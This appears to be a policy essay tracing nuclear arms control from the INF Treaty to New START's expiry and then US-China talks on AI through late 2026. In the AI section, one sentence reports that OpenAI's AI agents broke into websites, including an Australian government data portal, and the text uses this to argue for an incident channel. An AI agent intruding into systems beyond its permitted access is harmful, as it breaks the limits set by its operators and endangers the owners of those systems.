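A ban was in some ways easier to negotiate than a limit, because nobody had to decide how many missiles each country deserved, the question that had nearly wrecked the Washington conference of 1921. Counting British and French missiles would have brought the ratio problem back, but at Reykjavik Gorbachev had stopped asking the Americans to do so. Each side could still destroy the other, because the long-range missiles could reach the same targets.

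The hardest Soviet concession was giving up a new missile, the Oka, or SS-23. The Soviet Union had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit, but Shultz insisted on including it. Gorbachev agreed in April 1987 while Akhromeyev was out of the room, according to Savranskaya and Blanton. The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". A few weeks later a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 Okas.

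Shultz had been right to insist. In papers from October 1987, Soviet officials put the range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometres and advised against telling the Americans.

### Why Moscow let the inspectors in

American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases, counted what was there and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each country could then make up to 20 inspections a year at short notice for three years, and fewer for ten years after that. Inspectors also lived outside one missile factory in each country to check that no banned missiles came out. In 1960 Moscow had refused an American request for 20 visits a year to check for nuclear tests.

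Part of the explanation is technical. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security was mild here, since inspectors mostly saw missiles that were about to be destroyed and learned little about the remaining forces. A ban is also easier to check than a ceiling, because any missile found is a violation.

This cannot be the full explanation, because Moscow was willing to go further than the treaty required. According to records of the Washington summit in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on individual bombers under a treaty on long-range weapons. The American negotiator, Paul Nitze, replied, "We cannot agree to that." American officials had asked for intrusive inspection for thirty years, but some found they disliked the idea of Soviet officers on their own bases.

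The trade-off had eased largely for political reasons. The biggest change was in how the Soviet leadership saw the danger. In January 1986 Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. A government that believes this has much less to fear from inspectors than Khrushchev's did. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant that April, which officials at first tried to play down, also discredited the habit of secrecy.

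### Armies after the Wall

Arms control had achieved nothing on tanks and soldiers, the forces that would have decided who held Germany. NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna in 1973 on cutting their forces in central Europe, but after more than fifteen years they still could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had.

New talks opened in March 1989 and this time produced a treaty in twenty months. The Pact made the main concession early. In January 1989 it had published figures that gave it 59,470 tanks in Europe to NATO's 30,690. By the end of May, before the Polish election that began the revolutions, both alliances were proposing a limit of 20,000 each. By the Pact's count, it would have to give up about two-thirds of its tanks and NATO about a third. Gorbachev had already promised in December 1988 to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe and to let the countries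 there choose their own course. The Soviet Union therefore offered to give up its advantage in tanks before it lost its allies, but after it had decided not to hold them by force.

The treaty of November 1990 gave each alliance the same limits, from the Atlantic to the Urals:

- 20,000 tanks
- 30,000 other armoured vehicles
- 20,000 artillery pieces
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

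By then the equal limits on the two alliances meant little, since the new governments in Eastern Europe were no longer Soviet allies in any useful sense. The Soviet Union's share was 13,150 tanks, about 66 percent of NATO's 20,000. Before the signing, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles beyond the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

This sequence is close to what Morgenthau had predicted. The treaty on German unification, signed in September 1990, met his condition that the powers first agree on a distribution of power. But the political and military bargains still overlapped. Moscow accepted a united Germany inside NATO in return for a promise that the new state would keep no more than 370,000 soldiers and no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The two German armies had once totalled well over half a million men. West Germany also agreed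 to pay for the Soviet army's departure. The settlement thus included a limit on arms, as the Washington settlement had included limits on Pacific bases.

### Half the heavy missiles

START I took the longest. According to Gottemoeller, who worked on the treaty as a junior official, it cut deployed warheads from about 12,000 to 6,000 on each side. The treaty's counting rules overstated the reduction, because they counted a bomber loaded with several bombs as one warhead.

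The cut in the largest Soviet missiles mattered most for strategic stability. START I halved their number, from 308 to 154. In the earlier example, each warhead had an even chance of destroying a silo. Spread evenly over 1,000 silos, the old force's 3,080 warheads would leave about 120 intact, and the new force's 1,540 would leave about 365. Schelling had wanted this sort of agreement.

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Reykjavik on the START limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, and added the limit on heavy missiles at the Washington summit in 1987. The Soviet Union kept linking the treaty to SDI until September 1989, when Shevardnadze dropped the condition. He also agreed to tear down the Siberian radar that violated the ABM Treaty. The negotiators then spent almost two more years on cruise missiles, counting rules and inspection. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START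 in July 1991, after the political settlement, but most of the important limits had been agreed before it.

### A new leader or new missiles?

Historians disagree about what caused these two sequences. Some hold that Soviet politics changed and the treaties reflected the change. Others think the treaties sped up the change by showing each side what the other intended. Still others credit American weapons, which they believe forced Moscow to make peace and sign the treaties.

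The intermediate-range missiles are a fairly good test of the last view. Reagan proposed a ban in November 1981, and the Soviet government rejected it. Gorbachev accepted a wider ban in 1987. In between, the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in minutes, and Gorbachev came to power.

Gottemoeller credits the Pershing missiles, arguing that they made Soviet leaders realise an attack on their command centres might come without warning. Gorbachev called the missiles a gun pressed to the temple, and they surely helped to make a ban attractive. But the Soviets first responded in 1983 by walking out of the talks, and the deadlock lasted more than a year. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, finds that the Politburo already wanted to return to arms talks when Gorbachev took over. The American missiles may therefore have brought Moscow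 back to the talks, but it is hard to see the Soviet leaders of 1981 accepting the loss of the Oka missile or American inspectors outside a missile factory.

The evidence that SDI frightened Moscow into surrender is weaker. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, acknowledges that many Soviet officials later said something like this. But he also cites Gorbachev, who said in 1999 that "we were not afraid of SDI", and Dobrynin, the former ambassador, who recalled only a small rise in Soviet defence spending. Both men had reasons to deny that American pressure worked, and Gorbachev's decision to let the Reykjavik summit fail over SDI suggests that he did fear it in 1986. By early 1987, however, Soviet scientists had persuaded him that it would not work, and he made his largest concessions after his fear had faded. Yakovlev's case for untying the package also rested on Reagan's weakness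 at home, not on American strength.

American Foreign Relations, a reference work, argues that politics came first, attributing both the INF Treaty and START I largely to Gorbachev's initiative "as he was terminating the Cold War". Several of his decisions support this view. He decided to leave Afghanistan more than a year before the INF Treaty, and he announced the 1988 troop cuts without asking for anything in return. He wanted to revive the Soviet economy, and the arms race was expensive.

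### Did the treaties build trust?

Greiner argues in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the arms race had fed the distrust between the two powers, and that the treaty became possible only because Reagan and Gorbachev came to trust each other. In *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft and the Vision for a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, Kieninger (2021) calls Reagan's arms control diplomacy pivotal to the peaceful end of the Cold War. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, saw Soviet acceptance of inspection as a symbol of the new trust.

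Leffler explains how this could have worked on the Soviet side. Gorbachev saw Reagan's horror of nuclear war at Reykjavik, and it convinced him that the West did not threaten his country. He could then cut the army and loosen his hold on Eastern Europe while he tried to reform the Soviet system. When he reported on the Washington summit to the Politburo in December 1987, he said that the whole development of relations with the United States had depended on the missile treaty.

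Much of this evidence comes from Gorbachev and Chernyaev, who preferred a story about trust to one about defeat. The officials who wanted to hide the Oka's range were not relying on trust. Gorbachev had already decided to withdraw from Afghanistan, so a treaty cannot explain that decision, although it may have made the withdrawal easier to carry out.

The treaty had less effect on officials in Washington. Two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, told his superiors that Soviet reform was a "breathing space" before another rise in Soviet power. Reagan instructed in writing that the summit must not interfere with SDI, the defence budget or aid to anti-communist fighters. The Bush administration took office in January 1989 and spent its first months reviewing whether Gorbachev was sincere. American public opinion had moved sooner. In a *Washington Post* poll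 taken just after the summit, 65 percent of Americans had a favourable impression of Gorbachev.

Leffler points out that the revolutions of 1989 had their own causes in failing economies and governments that had lost their legitimacy. If Gorbachev's associates remembered correctly, arms control contributed, probably mainly by making him feel safe enough to keep his troops in their barracks. But a leader who wanted to hold Eastern Europe would not have let it go because of an agreement on missiles, so the treaties could only help a change that Gorbachev had begun.

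### Gray's paradox and the INF Treaty

Gray's paradox is that arms control works best when it is needed least. These years fit it better than any others in the Cold War, because the cuts grew deeper as the hostility faded. Edelman's CSBA paper makes the same point about the years after the Soviet collapse, when agreements on long-range weapons became "relatively easy".

The conventional forces treaty is the clearest example of the Cold War's end making arms control possible. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had failed to limit their armies while they were rivals, and they succeeded when the Warsaw Pact was falling apart. The treaty also fits Morgenthau's order, if the bargain over the German army counts as simultaneous with the settlement. The Stockholm agreement does not fit that order, but it falls within his allowance for technical agreements.

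The INF Treaty is harder for both men to explain. By the standard set out earlier it was an important agreement, since the Soviet Union gave up new missiles that its generals badly wanted to keep. A follower of Morgenthau might answer that the two powers had already met his textbook's condition by accepting the division of Europe at Helsinki in 1975. But that condition was still met in 1983, when the talks collapsed, so it cannot explain why they agreed in 1987.

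Gray's defenders have a better reply: the Soviet Union was already becoming less hostile. Its decision to leave Afghanistan is evidence of this from outside the arms talks. The treaty therefore came before a political settlement but after Soviet aims had changed. Vaynman's work on domestic political change would also predict an opening for arms control at such a time. But Gray's claim still holds only if a change of aims on one side is enough to end a rivalry, and in December 1987 few people in Washington believed the rivalry was over.

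START I is a mixed case, since the negotiators agreed on its main limits during the rivalry and finished it afterwards. It was also more useful than the paradox suggests, because Washington negotiated it to restrain a powerful enemy and then used it to deal with that enemy's collapse. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, leaving long-range nuclear missiles in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia. In 1992 all four countries accepted the treaty's obligations, and all except Russia promised to give up nuclear weapons.

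## Do arms agreements last when rivalry returns?

Between 2002 and 2026 Washington and Moscow gave up all the treaties that had limited their main forces. Renewed rivalry explains only part of this:

| Agreement | What happened | Reason the government gave | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | The United States left in June 2002 | Missile programmes in states such as North Korea and Iran | Republican support for missile defence |
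| Conventional forces treaty (1990) | Russia suspended it in December 2007 | NATO had expanded, and its members would not ratify an updated treaty | Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova |
| INF Treaty (1987) | The United States left in August 2019 | Russia had built a banned missile | China's missiles |
| New START (2010), inspections | Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 | American support for Ukraine | Inspections had already stopped for the pandemic |
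| New START, limits | They expired in February 2026 | Washington wanted a treaty that covered China and more Russian weapons | The war in Ukraine |

Political conflict between the two sides was the main cause only in 2007 and 2023.

### Leaving a treaty while relations are good

The ABM Treaty lasted through the worst years of the Cold War and ended when Washington and Moscow were on good terms. CSBA traces the American decision to withdraw back to August 1998, when North Korea tested a new missile soon after a national commission warned that such weapons were spreading. President Bill Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a defence against a small number of missiles, but the talks failed. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001.

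In December 2001, Vladimir Putin called the US decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake. Five months later, he and George W. Bush still signed a treaty that cut each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. Neither government feared the other much, which made it easy both to agree on new cuts and to drop old limits. The founders of arms control had relied on fear of a nuclear arms race to hold agreements together, and by 2002 little of that fear was left.

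The harm done by the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came later. The United States built 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, they could stop about eleven, far too few to matter to Russia. Moscow worried that larger defences might follow, and in 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as his answer to the withdrawal. In January 2025 President Donald Trump announced a much larger defence, the "Golden Dome".

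### Tank limits without two blocs

The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set equal limits for NATO and the Soviet bloc. By 2004 the Soviet bloc was gone and the Soviet Union's former allies in Eastern Europe had joined NATO, but those limits were still in force. The treaty's members had signed an update in 1999 that set limits for each country. NATO governments linked the update to a political dispute by refusing to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 Putin announced that Russia would stop applying the original treaty, citing the unratified update, NATO's growth and new American bases in Bulgaria and Romania.

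CSBA notes that the treaty gave no right to suspend it. CSBA grants that Moscow's complaints had some basis, but suspects that Russia was more interested in having a grievance than in resolving it. Russia left the treaty altogether in November 2023.

Of the five cases, this one fits Morgenthau's argument best. The powers signed the treaty just after agreeing on the terms for a united Germany, so it rested on a real settlement. But that settlement dealt with Germany and left open whether Georgia or Ukraine might join NATO. In April 2008 NATO declared that both would one day become members, and in August Russia invaded Georgia. A settlement can also break down, and the arms limits that depend on it are then likely to fail.

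### A ban that bound only two countries

Russian officials disliked the INF Treaty because China, Pakistan and Iran were building the missiles it banned Russia from having. According to CSBA, Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted such missiles in the south and east, not facing Europe. That year Washington and Moscow jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but none did.

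CSBA believes Russia decided around 2008 to build missiles that the INF Treaty banned, including the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so Russia could test and deploy a missile without American inspectors at its bases. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations of its own. About five years later, the Trump administration withdrew from the treaty.

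American officials had good reason to complain of Russian cheating on the INF Treaty, but they were also thinking about China. By 2020 the Pentagon counted more than 1,250 Chinese ground-launched missiles with ranges that the treaty banned, and the United States had none. Washington and Moscow had each come to want the banned weapons for use against a third country. This fits Morgenthau's view that political conflict causes states to arm, but the conflict was with a country outside the treaty. Better relations between Washington and Moscow would have made the cheating less alarming but would not have removed the motive for it.

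### New START after Crimea

New START gives the best evidence on whether limits can last without a settlement, because it was in force when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, twenty months after the war in Georgia. It limited each country to:

- 1,550 deployed long-range warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not

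When New START took effect in 2011, the United States had 882 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 521, so the Americans had to cut while Russia was free to add. Russia built up to 1,796 warheads by September 2016, well over the limit that would apply from February 2018. It was by then under Western sanctions over Ukraine, but it cut its warheads to 1,444 by the deadline. American inspectors kept visiting Russian bases throughout.

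This counts against Gray's "must fail" claim. His defenders can answer that Obama and Medvedev were trying to mend relations in 2010, and that the limits suited Russia, whose old missiles were wearing out. But the relevant compliance came after 2014, when neither government was trying to please the other.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections during the pandemic in 2020. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them, and in February 2023 Putin suspended the treaty. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists what was lost: short-notice inspections, regular exchanges of data, displays of new weapons and meetings of a joint commission that handled complaints.

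Inspections mattered most for counting warheads, which satellites cannot do. The treaty allowed ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and their hosts exposed its front so that the inspectors could count the warheads. If Russia had put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, one visit would have had a 20 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten visits an 89 percent chance. Without inspections, American officials reported that they had seen no sign of a Russian build-up beyond the limits, but could not confirm the number of warheads.

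Moscow's reasons were partly about secrecy. According to *Гатилов* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, they included Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases that inspectors would have visited. Moscow said NATO specialists had helped carry out the attacks. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security had eased under Gorbachev, but the war made it severe again. Political conflict ended the treaty's inspections first, and its numerical limits lasted three years longer.

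### Restraint without a treaty

New START allowed a single extension of five years, which Putin and President Joe Biden used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if Washington did too. Trump said the idea sounded good, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

That day the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally, possibly for six months. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the Kremlin confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, which is the same rule that players follow in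 the repeated game.

An informal arms deal works badly when neither side can see what the other is doing. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast by two arms control specialists, objected that a handshake deal would have no agreed definitions and no verification. Under New START, the US Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. If it reopened them all and put eight warheads on each missile, it could add 448 warheads, and Russia would struggle to find out. The United States and the Soviet Union had kept to a similar informal arrangement under the unratified SALT II treaty until 1986, but negotiators had spent years defining what counted, and satellites could check most of it.

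American officials gave two reasons for letting New START expire. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. He also told a Geneva conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", according to RFE/RL, because the United States now faced several. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030.

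A third power makes Morgenthau's ratio problem harder. If Washington insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Moscow insists on as many as Washington, both can be satisfied only if China has none. Moscow also wants to count British and French weapons, which makes even that solution impossible. Schelling would answer that a country whose submarines are safe need not match its enemies' combined total, but American policy has moved away from that view. China refuses to join talks until the two larger powers have made deep cuts. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from a University of Pennsylvania research centre, names both Ukraine and China's build-up as obstacles to extending New START. It argues that the old treaty approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved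 disputes.

Russia's position shifted over the year. In August an unnamed source in its foreign ministry told Kommersant (2026), in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, that there were no contacts on arms control and, in an example of linkage, that talks would become possible when American policy towards Russia improved. On 28 September the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. American officials had denied any informal deal, but there was still no sign that either country had deployed more than New START allowed. This may be due as much to the time it takes to load missiles as to restraint.

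### Arms for Taiwan

In July 2024 China gave a clear example of linkage when it announced that it would not discuss another round of nuclear arms control talks with the United States because Washington was still selling arms to Taiwan. Officials from the two countries had held their first such talks in several years in November 2023, and Beijing had no complaint about the talks themselves.

Nixon tried to make missile talks depend on Soviet help over Vietnam, but he failed because he wanted the talks too. Beijing was in a stronger position. It was building up its arsenal and did not want limits, so it lost little by staying away from talks. Even so, its pressure did not stop the arms sales. In February 2026, according to a press report that Liang cites, Beijing was privately warning that a further package worth up to $20 billion could derail Trump's planned visit.

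Washington also broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow, after three meetings under Biden, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Such talks are easy to suspend because a government that cancels a meeting gives up no weapons and can return later. The break with China was not complete, however. In 2026 Chinese and American officials met quietly on the margins of larger gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

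### Two sentences from Shenzhen

Chinese president Xi Jinping met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration, reproduced in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), has four points. Three are about reforming the United Nations, producing more refined petroleum and restraining the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, which is two sentences long, the three men repeated the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. They also promised a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks" and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

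The declaration sets no date or agenda for this dialogue and does not promise negotiations on limits. It does not mention New START, inspections, Ukraine, Taiwan or AI. CNA's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Putin admitted that the goals were not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply.

Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the statement in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control agreements, argues that the 2022 version was stronger because it named a world without nuclear weapons as the goal. He adds that the five powers have held a nuclear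 dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

China's agreement to three-way talks is new, and Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand that the others cut first. Trump's account of the private bargaining suggests that Beijing has not dropped that demand. He told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. The United States has 3,700 usable warheads and China has 620, according to estimates by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI quoted in Kommersant's *Три в уме*. The cut would reduce the American advantage from six to one to less than three to one, so the two governments would be arguing about a ratio, as the Japanese and Americans did in 1921.

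Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes a way around the ratio. The United States, Russia and China would each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. All three are already below that number, and satellites can count launchers, so none would have to scrap weapons or admit inspectors. Lewis accepts that China could still add warheads until it matched the others. The 1972 freeze on launchers also left warheads unlimited, and both superpowers put multiple warheads on their missiles. He wants the pledge mainly to buy time for talks.

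### What still works

The United States and Russia still carry out many of the smaller measures they negotiated during the Cold War, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Each runs a centre that exchanges messages with the other around the clock. On 11 September 2001, Washington used its centre to assure Moscow that American forces had not gone on alert against Russia.

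Russia treated the two kinds of agreement differently when Putin suspended New START in 2023. It barred American inspectors but said it would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches, as the two countries had agreed in 1988. A launch notice protects the sender immediately by lowering the risk that the other side will mistake a test for an attack, and it does not stop either country from arming against a third. A limit on warheads is useful to each side only if the other keeps to it, and checking that requires inspectors.

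Whether a political settlement came first seems to matter less than these differences. The conventional forces treaty followed a settlement and lasted fifteen years before Russia suspended it. The ABM Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed as rivals, lasted thirty. This is a small sample, and relations between the two powers were unusually friendly during the ABM Treaty's last decade. Still, the treaties that limited forces lasted for years after relations turned bad, and some ended for reasons that a settlement between the two powers would not have removed.

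China has almost no smaller agreements with the United States, and it has resisted calls to sign one on missile launches. It still told Washington in advance about the missiles it fired into the Pacific in 2024 and July 2026.

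## What have the United States and China agreed on AI while competing?

Since 2024 American and Chinese officials have held at least two formal rounds of talks on AI, and their presidents have discussed it at four summits. A promise to talk commits a government only to another meeting. A procedure tells officials what to do in a particular situation, as the 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches did. A limit forbids something that a government could otherwise do, as the 1972 freeze on launchers did. Most of what the two governments have agreed on AI is a promise to talk:

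| Step | Promise to talk | Procedure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Both wanted to keep talking | None | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Cooperate more on AI safety | None | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Start a government dialogue on AI | None | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Meet again in November | A channel for AI incidents, without published details | None |
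| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Work together on "reasonable regulations" | None announced | Humans take part in military decisions, according to an American official |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments' experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued separate accounts. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's report, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), left that out but included a Chinese protest against American "restrictions and repression" on AI, which the White House statement did not mention. The Chinese side also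 wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article, infers from the choice of delegates that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, while Washington saw them as a way to manage particular dangers. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led one delegation, and the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the other. The inference is plausible, though the Chinese delegation also included the ministries that regulate technology.

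When Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported, in almost the same words, that the leaders had agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. Neither sentence mentions AI, but both appear in paragraphs about AI.

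The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) also reports that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) mentions military AI only in its sentence on nuclear weapons. *Reading between lines Xi Biden's last meeting*, a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute, cites earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China towards the statement.

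China's agreement at Lima came four months after Beijing broke off nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing was therefore selective in linking arms control to Taiwan. It refused to discuss the size of its arsenal but accepted a principle about who controls it. Xi also told Biden in Lima that China had four red lines, including Taiwan and "China's development right", a phrase Beijing often uses when it objects to American technology restrictions.

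The Lima statement comes closest to a written limit, but neither side had to give up anything for it. The Pentagon had already promised human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and there is no public evidence that China planned to hand the launch decision to a machine. Neither government can check how the other's leaders would decide to launch. The statement also does not restrict what information software may give those leaders. Requiring a human to decide would not help much if that person believed a false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983.

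The Geneva delegations did not meet again before Biden left office. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about reviving the talks, and for more than a year the administration's negotiations with China dealt mainly with chips.

### "Strategic stability" in Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms control specialists use "strategic stability" for a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by rushing to build more nuclear weapons, but the two governments don't seem to have used it in that sense.

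China and the United States agreed to "strategic stability" in Beijing but meant different things by it, according to Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, 2026). Washington wanted relations calm enough for trade deals. Beijing meant that the United States should keep competition within "proper limits" and respect China's "core interests", above all its claim to Taiwan. Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention Taiwan.

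This was not a political settlement by the standard set out earlier, because the two governments adopted the same phrase for their relations without agreeing on their main dispute. Liu reaches a similar conclusion about the two new trade and investment boards the leaders set up, which she calls a way of managing the rivalry.

The White House also left AI out of its fact sheet. Beijing made the formal announcement four days after the summit, when Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026).

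American officials confirmed this only in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he had discussed guardrails with Xi, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite. After describing on CNBC how quickly American models such as Anthropic's Mythos were improving, he said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

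Bessent's aim is easier to reconcile with competition than the guardrails Trump was asked about. A deal to keep dangerous technology from third parties, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, need not slow down either rival.

### From the trade talks to an incident channel

In July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning official talks on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. Trump was meanwhile telling interviewers that the United States led "by a lot". People on each side could therefore present the talks as a concession to a weaker rival, which may have made them easier to defend at home.

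The talks took place in September, during the eighth round of US-China trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as calling them the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the negotiations. In 2024, diplomats and security officials handled AI.

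Putting AI into the trade talks had an obvious advantage, because those were the talks both presidents were following closely. But if the trade negotiations collapse, the AI dialogue could end too. That is a real possibility, since Trump and Xi extended their tariff truce by only two months when they met in Washington later that week.

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the most specific commitments so far. The White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", the next exchange "by November 2026" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes the same three elements.

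The main difference was over what to call AI. The White House uses "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and announced that Xi had agreed to use the new term. Chinese officials went on calling it AI.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Chinese statement reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum might be useful if software caused a military accident, though it is not specifically about AI.

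The incident channel could become a procedure, but so far the governments have published only their intention to set it up. The Soviet-American hotline agreement of 1963 specified the equipment and its upkeep, while nobody has announced who will answer the AI channel in Washington or Beijing. The two governments also haven't defined what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, or a market crash.

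There is a good case for such a channel. The American company OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, asks what would happen if agents like these got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would assure the other that such a breach was not a deliberate attack.

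President Johnson could use the hotline in 1967 to reassure Moscow about American aircraft because he knew where they were going. But a government may not learn that a company's software is out of control until the other side has noticed, and may then be tempted to keep quiet, as both superpowers did about false nuclear alarms. Neither the American nor the Chinese announcement requires the governments to report such incidents.

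### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

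An exchange on testing could have led to a concrete procedure, such as a common set of tests for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, but it is unclear whether the exchange took place. In September Bessent spoke of senior officials meeting again in Shenzhen, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. But Yonhap, the South Korean news agency that wrote the Korea Times report, took the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate round of the dialogue in November, anything on testing, or an announcement that the incident channel had opened.

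The leaders did discuss AI when they met on 19 November, on the edge of a summit of Pacific economies. There is no joint text, and those who described the conversation gave different versions of it:

- Xinhua reported that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
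- Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed that at least some minimal limits were a good thing. When asked what these were, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, a report on a Hong Kong news site.
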